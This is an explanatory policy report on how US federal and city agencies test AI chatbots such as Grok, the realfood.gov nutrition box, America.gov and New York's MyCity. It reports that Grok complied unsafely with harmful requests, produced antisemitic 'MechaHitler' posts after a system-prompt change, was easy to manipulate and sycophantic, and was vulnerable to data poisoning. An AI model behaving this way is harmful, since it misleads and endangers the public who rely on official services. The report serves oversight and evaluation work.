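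FedScoop connected this work to ViolentUTF, a red-teaming tool whose code a GSA-affiliated developer had published on GitHub. A guide in the project covers harms such as toxicity and misinformation. GSA did not say whether it also used other red-teaming tools. Published code can show what kinds of tests a tool supports, but not which prompts GSA used on a particular model, how many answers were unsafe or how many unsafe answers GSA would accept. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that one repository mentioning GSA's work with Grok disappeared from public view in July 2025 after reporters asked about it.

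Whitman said that GSA approves whole "families" of models based on these evaluations, and that staff take the results to a safety board, which considers whether the family meets its standards. He did not say what score a family needs to pass. Approving a whole family saves time, but a smaller or newer model in it can behave differently from the ones GSA tested.

GSA's evaluations also cover the model rather than the finished assistant. Each agency makes its own decision about risk, and GSA invites agencies to build their own chatbots on USAi. Agencies will add documents and instructions to these chatbots that the central testers have never seen. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, acknowledged this limit in 2025, saying that USAi shows users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores but that users still have to "vet and verify and validate" what they use.

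Each agency also gets its own copy of USAi, and GSA cannot see other agencies' usage data. This protects the agencies' privacy, but it means GSA may not find out when a model it approved gives bad answers at another agency.

GSA now presents the platform differently. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA began charging for USAi around the start of September 2026. Agencies pay a platform fee plus the cost of use. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, said that GSA handles acquisition and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". This is a good offer for tests of the model, but a team that takes Palmer literally will launch an assistant that nobody has tested with the team's own documents.

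### The 2025 tests and the purchase agreement

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler content on X, Musk's social network, and called itself "MechaHitler". This apparently happened after someone added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. The episode resembled GSA's negative-prompt test, but it was unintentional and happened on a public platform. xAI later removed the instruction, apologized and blamed a code update.

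GSA was already preparing to offer Grok to agencies. xAI announced that month that it had joined GSA's contract catalog, the Multiple Award Schedule. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok*, which draws partly on emails obtained by Wired, a planned partnership then fell apart and GSA reportedly removed xAI from the catalog. In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, reportedly emailed staff to put it back.

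Meanwhile, GSA's AI safety team examined Grok 3 and Grok 4 with help from the agency's data scientists. An official described the work in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The testers tried to reproduce the reported behavior and find its root cause, and they looked for systematic bias. They gave the results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. Whitman was both chief data officer and chief AI officer. The official did not mention the safety board, so it is unclear who made the final decision.

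GSA announced the agreement on September 25, 2025. Agencies could buy Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, for 42 cents through March 2027. That was the lowest price and the longest term of any deal in GSA's OneGov discount program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). The official mentioned only Grok 3 and Grok 4 when describing the tests, so GSA may have treated Grok 4 Fast as part of an approved model family. The agreement also included what GSA (2025) called an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP's security requirements.

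Testing Grok can cost thousands of times more than its price of 42 cents. If an expert needs ten minutes to mark each answer, a test of 200 questions takes about 33 hours. An agency has to pay for that work if it wants to know whether its assistant is accurate, and a discount from the vendor doesn't reduce that cost.

Several Democratic lawmakers objected to the government's work with Grok, and more than 30 advocacy groups told OMB that using it would conflict with the administration's rules on ideological neutrality. GSA had apparently tested for the same faults that worried them. But it did not publish the number of prompts, the results or the guidelines, so critics could not check whether Grok 4 had improved or GSA had set a low standard.

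### The report on "unguarded configurations"

A GSA team that studies AI later reached a much more negative conclusion. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), published in late February, reported that the team had sent top GSA officials a report on Grok's safety problems. The team wrote that the failures went beyond rare cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

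"Unsafe compliance" means that the model carries out a harmful request. An unguarded configuration is presumably one without protective instructions or filters, as in Whitman's test with no system prompt. The result therefore measures how much protection the model itself provides, not how often users of a finished assistant would see a harmful answer.

Suppose the bare model complies with a share *c* of harmful requests, and an output filter catches a share *f* of the resulting answers. The share of harmful requests that still succeed is

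$$c(1-f).$$

If one model complies with 40% of harmful requests and another with 6%, a filter that catches 95% of unsafe answers reduces those rates to 2% and 0.3%. Both might look acceptable in a test of the finished assistant. But if the filter breaks, or an agency never installs one, the rates are 40% and 6%. The 2% may also be an underestimate, because an unusual wording that gets past the model's training may get past the filter too.

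The finding therefore matters most for a platform like USAi, where agencies that build chatbots have to supply much of the protection themselves, and some will do it badly. It is weaker evidence about xAI's own finished product, which includes whatever guardrails xAI has added.

This difference could also explain why GSA staff criticized Grok a few months after the agency cleared Grok 4 in September. The safety team's guidelines may have required guardrails that the later tests left out. The two teams may also have tested different versions or used different standards. GSA could clear this up by publishing both sets of results.

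USAi still did not offer Grok when the Journal published its report, largely because of safety concerns, according to people familiar with the matter. GSA officials had nonetheless received instructions to put xAI's logo on the platform. The site displayed the logo but offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a federal employee could easily have assumed that Grok had passed testing.

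Gruenbaum replied that GSA evaluates frontier models, including xAI's, through "a comprehensive internal review process". He added that GSA had "followed established procedures" and was determined "to keep it on schedule", which probably refers to the purchasing catalog. He did not dispute the finding or say how officials had weighed it. He was defending his own program, since his service negotiates the discount deals.

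Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Futurism wrote that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the warnings had reached the agency's head, Ed Forst. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* makes similar points. Both rely on the Journal, so neither independently confirms its story. The direct quotation from the report and Gruenbaum's decision not to deny it are better reasons to believe the story.

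### Concerns at the Pentagon

Defense officials had doubts about Grok before GSA did. The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, such as Anthropic's Claude. The review is classified, but people familiar with it described its conclusion to the Journal. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because it thought xAI had not red-teamed its technology enough.

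People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which manipulated or false data corrupts the material a model relies on. An ordinary test set can miss this weakness, because the assistant may answer every question correctly until someone introduces the bad data.

The Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would operate inside the department's network. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February. His staff had sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, although his public farewell only praised his team.

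Officials had some reasons to want Grok. They found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Its willingness to comply, which worries safety testers, may be an advantage there. xAI had also agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. Neither reason shows that Grok is reliable enough for general use. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude peers across the capabilities the department needs.

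Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the plan to use Grok in classified systems (Warren, 2026). She asked him to explain by March 30 how the department had dealt with each concern in the GSA and NSA analyses, and whether it had put Grok through any test and evaluation process, "as is typical in all other DoD acquisition contexts". Her letter raises the possibility that the department had skipped this process, but does not establish that it did.

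### The link on realfood.gov

The federal government launched realfood.gov in January 2026 to promote its new dietary guidelines. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted it. A nonprofit paid for a Super Bowl advertisement on February 8 that sent viewers there. That weekend, a question box appeared on the site with the words "Use Grok to get real answers about real food".

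404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* reported that any question typed into the box on realfood.gov took the visitor to Grok, rather than to an assistant of the government's own. xAI appears to have supplied everything except the box, whereas New York's chatbot at least used the city's documents and instructions.

This arrangement caused problems even when the answers were good. Nextgov/FCW found that visitors could ask only a few questions before Grok prompted them to sign up, and that it was sometimes unavailable because of high demand. A load test would have shown whether the service could handle the audience of a Super Bowl advertisement. xAI also trains its models on conversations unless the user opts out or switches to a private mode. Both options require an account, so a visitor who mentioned a health condition without signing in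 could not opt out.

The timing was also poor, because the government began sending people to xAI's public Grok service only weeks after users had got it to produce sexualized images of real people. According to Warren's letter, researchers estimated that there were about three million such images, including more than 23,000 of children. The images showed that the service's guardrails had failed badly, though a failure in an image tool is not direct evidence about nutrition answers.

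### What reporters found

Reporters began testing the box within days. In *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, published by Wired on February 10, Mullin (2026) reported that Grok contradicted the guidelines the website existed to promote. The clearest conflict was over protein. The new guidelines recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams a day per kilogram of body weight, while Grok recommended 0.8, according to Briefly's summary of the article. For a 70-kilogram person, that is 84 to 112 grams a day under the guidelines and 56 under Grok's recommendation.

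Grok probably did not invent its number, since 0.8 grams is the long-standing US recommendation for adults. It may have learned the figure from the many pages written before the guidelines changed. Some nutritionists would also call it the better answer. But a visitor to an official site about the new guidelines would reasonably expect an answer based on them. Grok's answer was not, so it failed on what the UK Government Digital Service calls groundedness.

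When STAT, a health news outlet, asked Grok how trustworthy the guidelines' new food pyramid was, Grok gave a mixed verdict (*We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*). eMarketer's *New gov’t nutrition hub promotes Grok as tool for food advice* cites STAT's finding that Grok sometimes contradicted the pyramid. An independent assistant that criticizes official advice can be valuable to the public, but an agency should choose to offer one deliberately and tell visitors that the answers are not the government's.

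The off-topic questions produced worse results. 404 Media asked about a dangerous non-dietary use of food and about cannibalism. Grok answered both, and the first answer could lead to an injury. Crude questions are predictable misuse of any public chat box, so a competent tester would have tried some. Grok was also unlikely to decline them as off-topic, because it is a general chatbot and nothing suggests that the site had restricted it to nutrition.

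The reporters asked too few questions to establish an error rate, but the faults were easy to find. "How much protein should I eat?" would be among the first questions in any test set for this website. Lindsay Malone, a dietitian quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Nutrition's Lindsay Malone discusses misleading nutrition information given by AI tool* (2026), said that Grok could give inconsistent or misleading advice.

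Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told STAT she thought AI could provide convenient, tailored and cheap nutrition advice, which many people cannot get from a professional. But she said models needed much more testing on nutrition questions before the public used them widely, and certainly before the government promoted them.

### What changed, and whether anyone had tested it

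After Nextgov/FCW sent questions on February 9, the site's wording changed from "Use Grok" to "Use AI", but the box still led to grok.com. The new wording was slightly worse for visitors, who could no longer tell from the site which company would receive their questions. Kyle Diamantas, who leads the Food and Drug Administration's food program, later advertised the box as an "AI integration" that would give parents and consumers clear answers.

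No pre-launch test is on record. Nextgov/FCW asked the White House, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture why they chose Grok, whether there was a contract, and what guardrails would keep the answers accurate. None answered those questions. Someone may have tried the box informally before it went live, but a tester who compared even a few answers with the guidelines would probably have noticed the conflict over protein.

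A White House official told Nextgov/FCW that the box led to the public version of Grok, "which is also an approved government tool". GSA, however, had cleared Grok 4 for agencies to use under its safety team's guidelines. The public service has its own system prompt and filters, which xAI can change at any time without telling the government, so even a thorough test of the version sold to agencies would be weak evidence of what a visitor to grok.com would see.

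### Whether a link counts as agency use of AI

OMB's rules for agency AI do not clearly cover cases where an official website sends people to an outside chatbot. One view is that the government merely provided a link. Agencies often link to private websites without testing them, and visitors who followed this link left the government's site and dealt with xAI under xAI's terms. The White House official made a similar point, saying that people could use any AI model they chose.

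The other view is more convincing, because a visitor would reasonably think that the government had chosen Grok to explain its guidelines and stood behind the answers. The site put a question box on an official page and promised "real answers", rather than listing Grok among several outside resources, and a senior official called this an integration. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Nextgov/FCW that the arrangement "trades on public trust in the government".

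Even so, classifying the website's use of Grok as agency use would probably not have made testing mandatory. An agency can argue that AI is high-impact only when it affects the agency's own decisions, and visitors decide for themselves what to eat. The agency could therefore publish an untested nutrition assistant without breaking the rules.

If the government bought nothing, the purchasing rules offer no more protection, because OMB's memo on language models and GSA's contract clause apply only through contracts. A free link gives an agency no right to documents, notice of changes or access for testing. The government therefore had less control over the Grok service it linked to than over the others it offered, even though the linked service had the largest audience.

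### Grok on America.gov

Grok now has a larger official role, although GSA staff warned about it in February. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a public assistant, as a single place to ask about federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same design studio built it, GSA operates it, and it runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. It draws on about 29,000 government websites and links to the pages behind each answer.

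These facts do not necessarily conflict. America.gov uses the model with guardrails and official sources, and xAI may have improved the model since the report. The government can also change how the assistant behaves, which it could not do on realfood.gov. But GSA would need to test the finished assistant to know whether the guardrails are strong enough, and the launch coverage describes no such test.

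The guardrails changed on the first day. The assistant initially told the Associated Press, correctly, that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the outcome of the 2020 election. While President Trump was still speaking at the launch, it began to refuse political questions. A change made that quickly is unlikely to have gone through a long test set first. A filter for political questions can also block ordinary ones. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) lists helping people register to vote among the advertised uses, so testers would need to check that the assistant still answers questions about registration.

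Scribner also notes that the site does not prominently identify the models it uses. This makes outside testing harder, because Grok and Gemini may make different mistakes. If Grok handled one question in ten, only about ten answers in a 100-question test would come from Grok, and the site's average score could hide a serious problem with them.

Wrong answers will matter more in 2027, when the government plans to let people complete applications and renewals through the site, because they can lead people to fill out forms incorrectly.

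### Central tests that bind one platform

GSA's evaluations decide whether a model joins USAi, but Grok could reach the government and the public by other routes.

| Route | Who can use Grok this way | Checks on record |
|---|---|---|
| USAi | Nobody, as of late February 2026 | GSA's evaluations, required before any model joins |
| 42-cent agreement | Agencies that buy it | GSA's tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4, with unpublished results |
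| Pentagon contract | Defense staff | Reviews that raised concerns, including a classified one |
| realfood.gov | The public | None |
| America.gov | The public | None described at launch |

Shive was right that each agency has to judge the risk of its own use rather than rely only on one central test. A model that is too compliant for an open platform may be fine for scheduling social media posts, one of the uses the Department of Health and Human Services reported for Grok.

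But that argument holds only if the agency knows what the central testers found. GSA sent its warning to its own top officials, and the public learned of it from a newspaper nearly three weeks after the box appeared on realfood.gov. By then, the favorable result had reached the White House without its conditions, and officials there had used the word "approved" to defend a version of Grok that GSA had not cleared.

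Agencies can also start using a model before completing their own checks. The Energy Department was trying out Grok as a general chatbot at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. Staff were using it to summarize material and answer questions while the department's inventory listed the pre-deployment testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma*, calls this unacceptable. The department may have broken no rule, since OMB requires the minimum practices only for high-impact uses and exempts certified pilots.

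In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen argues that existing guidance obliges the government to suspend Grok until a full review shows that it is safe, because agencies have to reconsider an approval when new evidence appears. He answers the objection that every language model has flaws by saying that other models' flaws do not excuse Grok's. The evidence he cites would justify a new review, but his claim that the government is legally obliged to suspend Grok is weaker. OMB's firm requirement to stop using AI with unmanageable risks covers only high-impact uses, and most of Grok's known uses in civilian agencies are probably not high-impact.

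Federal agencies have made little internal use of Grok so far. Reuters examined more than 400 federal AI uses from 2025 and found Grok in only three, according to The American Bazaar. That count predates both the realfood.gov link and America.gov, where people with questions for the government can encounter Grok without choosing it.

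## Why agencies struggle to evaluate vendors' systems

To test an assistant, an agency needs staff with time, access to the finished tool, questions with known correct answers, and a contract that lets it act on the results. Many agencies lack at least one of these. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, examines 13 AI purchases in depth. Officials at every agency in the review said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so they illustrate problems but can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

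### Too few people who can test

New York City meant to build the MyCity portal with its own staff. Its technology office, OTI, told the New York City Comptroller that it had too few staff to do so, so it hired about 50 vendors under more than 120 agreements. The vendors' work included planning, development and even quality assurance testing. These figures cover the whole portal, and the auditors do not say how many vendors worked on the chatbot.

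A city that pays contractors to build and test a system still needs its own staff to judge the work. OTI paid one contractor $2.5 million but could not show the auditors the roadmap or detailed project plans listed in the contracts. OTI says it never expected a final plan, but it conceded "staffing challenges since the beginning of this project" and said a larger in-house team would help it rely less on consultants. Its January 2026 budget plan included 24 full-time employees to replace 16 consultants.

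Officials at all five federal agencies that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) interviewed about buying AI said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. A Department of Veterans Affairs team buying software for benefits claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor. In a July 2025 report on generative AI, GAO found that six of 12 agencies had trouble attracting and developing people with the right expertise. Reported uses of generative AI at 11 of those agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

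The federal workforce has shrunk since then. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 employees left in 2025 and agencies hired about 127,000. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a net loss of over 11% at the 22 agencies that supplied data. The government pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff that year, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

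The Biden administration recruited at least 200 AI experts, but nobody seems to know how many of them could have evaluated a language model assistant. Langevin notes that many were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, and that it is now hard to tell how many remain.

The government's main effort to replace this talent is Tech Force, which recruits mostly early-career technologists. It aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reports that 10 had started work by May. That count excludes recruits who had not yet started, and FedScoop described the first cohort as halfway to its initial goal. The previous administration's AI hiring drive brought in around 250 people in a year,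 according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*.

Tech Force also has a possible conflict of interest. OPM lists OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft among Tech Force's private partners, and some partners will lend employees to the government. An employee lent by an AI company should not evaluate that company's assistant or a competitor's.

Staff losses have disrupted AI work at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In a March 2026 report, GAO found that the team overseeing AI at the IRS had lost over three-quarters of its staff in early 2025. The procurement office lost over 40% between May and June. A third team lost half its staff and two staffing contracts, and paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects.

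The public used the IRS's voice bots and chatbots in nearly 25 million sessions during the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million the year before. Some of these bots may run on older technology than language models, but someone still has to check what they tell taxpayers. In February 2026 the IRS reinstated its internal expert review of high-impact AI uses, but it remained under a hiring freeze and had not identified which AI skills it needed.

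The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). GAO found that the department had reported 378 AI uses by then.

Some officials have concluded that software will have to do more work unsupervised. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, said of human checks that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He would still give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. Those are sensible security controls, but an agency can't use them to determine whether an answer is right. If nobody will check answers after launch, testing before launch matters more, because it may be the last time a knowledgeable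 person looks at them.

### What queries to a closed model reveal

An agency can find wrong answers without seeing inside the model. Testers can query the finished assistant to estimate its error rate, repeat questions to check for consistency, count wrongful refusals and time the replies. Reporters and auditors found the faults in New York's chatbot this way. OMB's fallback for agencies without access to the model is therefore adequate for measuring accuracy.

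Queries are much less useful for explaining a fault than for finding one. An outdated answer could come from an old page, the model's training data or a hidden instruction from the vendor. Each cause needs a different repair, and without a record of the retrieved passages, the tester has to guess which one is responsible. Defense officials told GAO in 2025 that it remains unclear how generative AI systems arrive at certain outputs. Queries also cannot show whether the vendor trained the model on similar questions, which would inflate its score.

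Agencies' tests can also miss rare faults. Suppose a model goes wrong only when a question contains a particular phrase, and one question in 10,000 does. A random test of 300 questions has about a 3% chance of including that phrase, but a service that receives 10,000 questions a day would get one containing it about once a day.

Access to the model's weights would not solve these problems for most agencies, since even specialists can explain only a small part of what a large model does. A version with its safeguards reduced or removed would be more useful, because the agency could use it to see how much it depends on filters. Developers frequently give such versions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, for national security testing, but an ordinary benefits office is unlikely to get one.

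### When the vendor runs the test

An agency short of staff may ask the vendor to run its questions and report a score. The vendor has the engineers and computing power, and it may do the work honestly. But it also wants the sale, and it makes many small choices that affect the score, such as which version to run, how to count refusals and whether a half-right answer passes. In New York, OTI and the auditors used the same judgments but different denominators, and their accuracy rates differed by several points.

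Selective reporting can mislead even if every individual score is accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 85% of answers right and the agency wants 90%. On a random set of 100 questions, it has about a 10% chance of reaching 90% by luck. A vendor that ran five separate sets and reported only the best would have a chance of

$$1-0.9^5\approx 0.41.$$

The agency can guard against this by keeping the questions secret until the day of the test, watching the run and marking the answers itself, but then it does most of the work it wanted to avoid.

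The contract may also prevent an agency from requiring tests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a generative AI tool, since retired, to help communities plan for disasters. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could add. Officials told GAO that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features.

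### Only the agency knows the right answers

A vendor can supply general questions about tax or housing, but it cannot decide what counts as a correct answer for a particular agency. For the expired parking permit, someone has to know the county's current rule and decide whether an answer that omits the hospital exception should fail, which is a policy decision. A technologist from Tech Force could not make that decision, and neither could a second model, which would probably have learned the old rule.

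Agencies can easily lose what their staff learn about a system if nobody writes it down. FEMA staff noticed that a tool for assessing disaster damage from aerial images was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no written record, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might never have learned what to test.

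Sometimes nobody has decided what the tool is for. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot GSA had not requested. Without a stated purpose, testers do not know which questions the chatbot should answer and which to decline.

Writing and marking a test set takes considerable but limited work. The table gives estimates for 300 questions and two reviewers, both specialists from the agency. The times are assumptions, and the marking time of ten minutes per answer is the same as that assumed for Alaska's lawyers.

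| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write each question, find the rule and draft the correct answer | One specialist, 20 minutes per question | 100 |
| Check the draft answers | The other specialist, 5 minutes per question | 25 |
| Mark the assistant's answers | Both specialists separately, 10 minutes per answer | 100 |
| Settle disagreements | 15% of answers, 10 minutes with both present | 15 |
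| Total | | 240 |

The estimated total of 240 hours is three 40-hour weeks for each reviewer. The total would range from 120 hours if every task took half as long to 480 if every task took twice as long. The calendar time could be longer because specialists have other duties. At the pace of the Icelandic review, the 600 separate marks alone would take almost nine weeks.

Money is a smaller obstacle. At Tech Force salaries of about $130,000 to $195,000, 240 hours of specialists' time would cost roughly $15,000 to $22,000 before overheads. Most benefits specialists probably earn less than that. New York spent nearly $600,000 on its chatbot's foundations, so a test of this size would have added less than 4%. But an agency may not be able to spare its specialists, who often also answer the phones.

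Those hours give the agency a fairly precise estimate of the assistant's accuracy. If the questions are a random sample and the assistant answers 90% correctly, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

### A new model can void an old test

A test result describes the version of the model that was tested. When a vendor replaces the model, the new one may rely on different passages, follow the instructions less strictly or refuse different questions, even though the agency's pages and prompt are the same. If the old model answered 300 test questions without an error, that result no longer supports an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate. It is still some evidence, since a model with a minor update will probably behave similarly, but nobody can quantify how strong that evidence is.

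The overall score can also hide new errors in an updated assistant. Suppose the old version answers 270 of 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 273. The new version may have corrected 15 old errors and made 12 new ones. If all 12 concern exceptions for people in hospital, the agency may prefer the old version. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions question by question.

Slow purchasing makes vendors' systems harder to evaluate. VA leaders told GAO that a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years to award, long enough for a vendor to replace its model several times.

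An agency can also invalidate its own test results by changing the system after testing it. New York's auditors noted that OTI kept updating the data behind its chatbot, which may have contributed to the chatbot's inconsistent answers. Even if the vendor freezes the model, a change to the documents or the prompt calls for at least a partial retest.

A retest costs less than the first test because the questions already exist. Under the assumptions above, marking all 300 answers again and settling disagreements takes 115 hours. An agency could reduce this by having a second model pick out the answers that changed in substance. If it flagged 60, the two specialists could mark them in 20 hours. They would also need some time to mark a sample of the rest, in case the model missed any changes. But a budget that covers only pre-launch testing has no money for retests.

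### Agreements for a dollar or less

In August 2025, GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as part of its OneGov program. OpenAI and Anthropic each charged $1, and Google charged 47 cents. xAI followed in September, charging 42 cents.

These prices weaken an agency's position. Buyers usually put pressure on a vendor by threatening to withhold payment, but withholding 42 cents gives a vendor little reason to fix an assistant. A free or nearly free tool also tends to come without a project budget, so nobody has set aside 240 hours of specialists' time. Because GSA has already negotiated the terms, an agency may also skip comparing proposals, the stage at which it would normally test several products.

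The larger cost comes later, after staff have spent a year building their habits, saved prompts and perhaps whole assistants around one product. If the vendor then asks for a normal price, the agency has to pay it or retrain everyone. A senior GSA official warned against committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista and Ask Jeeves, two search engines that lost out to Google. An agency that has never tested the alternatives will struggle to tell which products those are.

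The low prices also let agencies compare products in a way that few other purchases allow. An agency could license all four companies' products for less than $3 and run the same 300 questions through each. Writing and checking the questions takes 125 hours, and marking takes 115 hours per product, for a total of 585 hours. Vendors have a reason to cooperate during the discount period because they want agencies to renew at full price. Managers of Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes images, similarly gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before making larger commitments.

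GSA can also bargain for the whole government, which no single agency can do, and its new contract clause secures a right to run automated tests. The cheap agreements therefore leave agencies powerless mainly when an agency treats the price as the whole cost and lets the trial period pass without testing the system.

### What shared help can and cannot fix

Agencies could pool some of this work. The table compares three ways of doing so.

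| Gap | CAISI's help through GSA | Reuse of other agencies' results | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Supplies methods and tools, but agencies still need people to use them | Saves duplicated work | Supply skilled testers if the agency can pay |
| Access | May improve it for models on USAi | Adds none | Add none unless the contract allows it |
| Test material | Leaves this to the agency | Covers only questions that agencies share | Can draft it, but the agency must approve the answers |
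| Model updates | Promises tools for measuring performance after launch | Results go out of date | Can retest, for a further fee |
| Bargaining power | Gives GSA better evidence | Shows buyers which faults others found | Give the agency evidence the vendor did not produce |

CAISI and GSA announced their agreement in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says that CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in staff's real work on USAi. CAISI and GSA also plan to write guidelines for pre-deployment assessments. GSA says that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that other agencies will get checklists for assessing tools for their own missions.

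All five agencies told GAO that they found it hard to choose test methods, and NIST officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet. A benefits office could learn from a good guideline how to sample questions, how many to ask and how to compare two versions of a system, but it would still have to supply the answers itself.

Neither announcement includes a deadline or a commitment to test an agency's finished assistant, which the UK's AI Security Institute did for GOV.UK Chat. CAISI also has other demands on its time. Its agreements with AI developers center on national security, and NIST lists evaluations of Chinese models among CAISI's recent work.

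Reusing results should be the cheapest remedy, but agencies have to record them first. OMB tells agencies to share what they learn about buying AI through an online repository run by GSA. GAO found that GSA, VA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security were not systematically collecting these lessons. For instance, VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials documented no lessons from the decision, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

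A shared result is useful only if it comes with the model version, the date, the settings and an explanation of how the testers marked the answers. Lists of attacks, off-topic requests and contract terms transfer well between agencies, but scores on one agency's documents do not. Sharing test questions widely makes them more likely to reach vendors, who could then train on them, so agencies may do better to share methods and results and keep some questions private.

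Outside evaluators can bring skill and independence if the agency chooses and pays them. The Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, already contracts for test and evaluation services. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) names universities, think tanks and federally funded research centers as possible sources of advice, but does not commit them to any testing.

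Hiring outside evaluators reduces an agency's work but does not eliminate it. Suppose a firm drafts the 300 questions and answers from the agency's pages and does one of the two rounds of marking. The agency's specialists should then spend longer checking the drafts, say ten minutes per question, because the firm does not know the rules as well as they do. They would need roughly 108 hours: 50 for checking, 50 for their own marking and about eight for settling disagreements. That is less than half the original estimate, but a small agency could still struggle to find the time. As an example of an agency with few resources, Langevin cites the one that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., which was still writing its basic procedures for overseeing AI.

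## Which requirements would have caught these failures

An agency that has the staff, access and contract terms to test an assistant may still have no duty to do so. Each failure in New York, at VA and on realfood.gov therefore raises three questions: whether the federal duty to test would have applied, whether a test that met OMB's wording would have revealed the fault, and whether anything would then have stopped the launch.

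The table applies OMB's current memo on agency use of AI, M-25-21, to all five failures. New York's results are hypothetical because federal rules do not bind cities. According to Friedler and Selbst, OMB also issued its first such memo on March 28, 2024, six months after the city launched its chatbot and one day before reporters published the chatbot's wrong answers.

| Failure | Would the duty to test have applied? | Would the required test have revealed the fault? | Would anything have stopped the launch? |
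|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity's wrong legal advice (hypothetical) | Probably not, because business owners acted on the answers and the agency decided nothing | Very likely, if someone who knew the law marked the answers | No |
| MyCity's inconsistent replies (hypothetical) | Probably not, because the agency decided nothing | Only if testers asked the same question more than once | No |
| VA's untested clinical use | Yes, on a fair reading, but VA did not class the chat tools as high-impact | Very likely, if VA had tested clinical prompts | The lack of a test should have, but a poor result might not have |
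| realfood.gov's conflict with the dietary guidelines | Probably not, and a link may not count as agency use at all | Almost certainly, if testers compared the answers with the guidelines | No |
| realfood.gov's unsafe answers | Probably not, and a link may not count as agency use at all | Only if testers asked off-topic questions | No |

In four of the five rows, the rules would probably have failed because the agency could have skipped the test. No official used the assistant's answers to decide anything, so the agency could have classed the tool as not high-impact. New York could not have skipped the test by calling its chatbot a pilot, however, because OMB exempts only pilots of limited scale and duration, and the chatbot was open to everyone with no end date.

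VA is different because its staff used the chat tools in patient care, and OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes diagnosis and treatment. VA's defence was that clinicians make the decisions, but OMB states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes the Office of Personnel Management's narrow reading for hiring, and even that reading assumes that an official "independently reviews supporting data" before adopting the output. To meet that standard, a doctor who has a chat tool summarize other people's records would have to read them all, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

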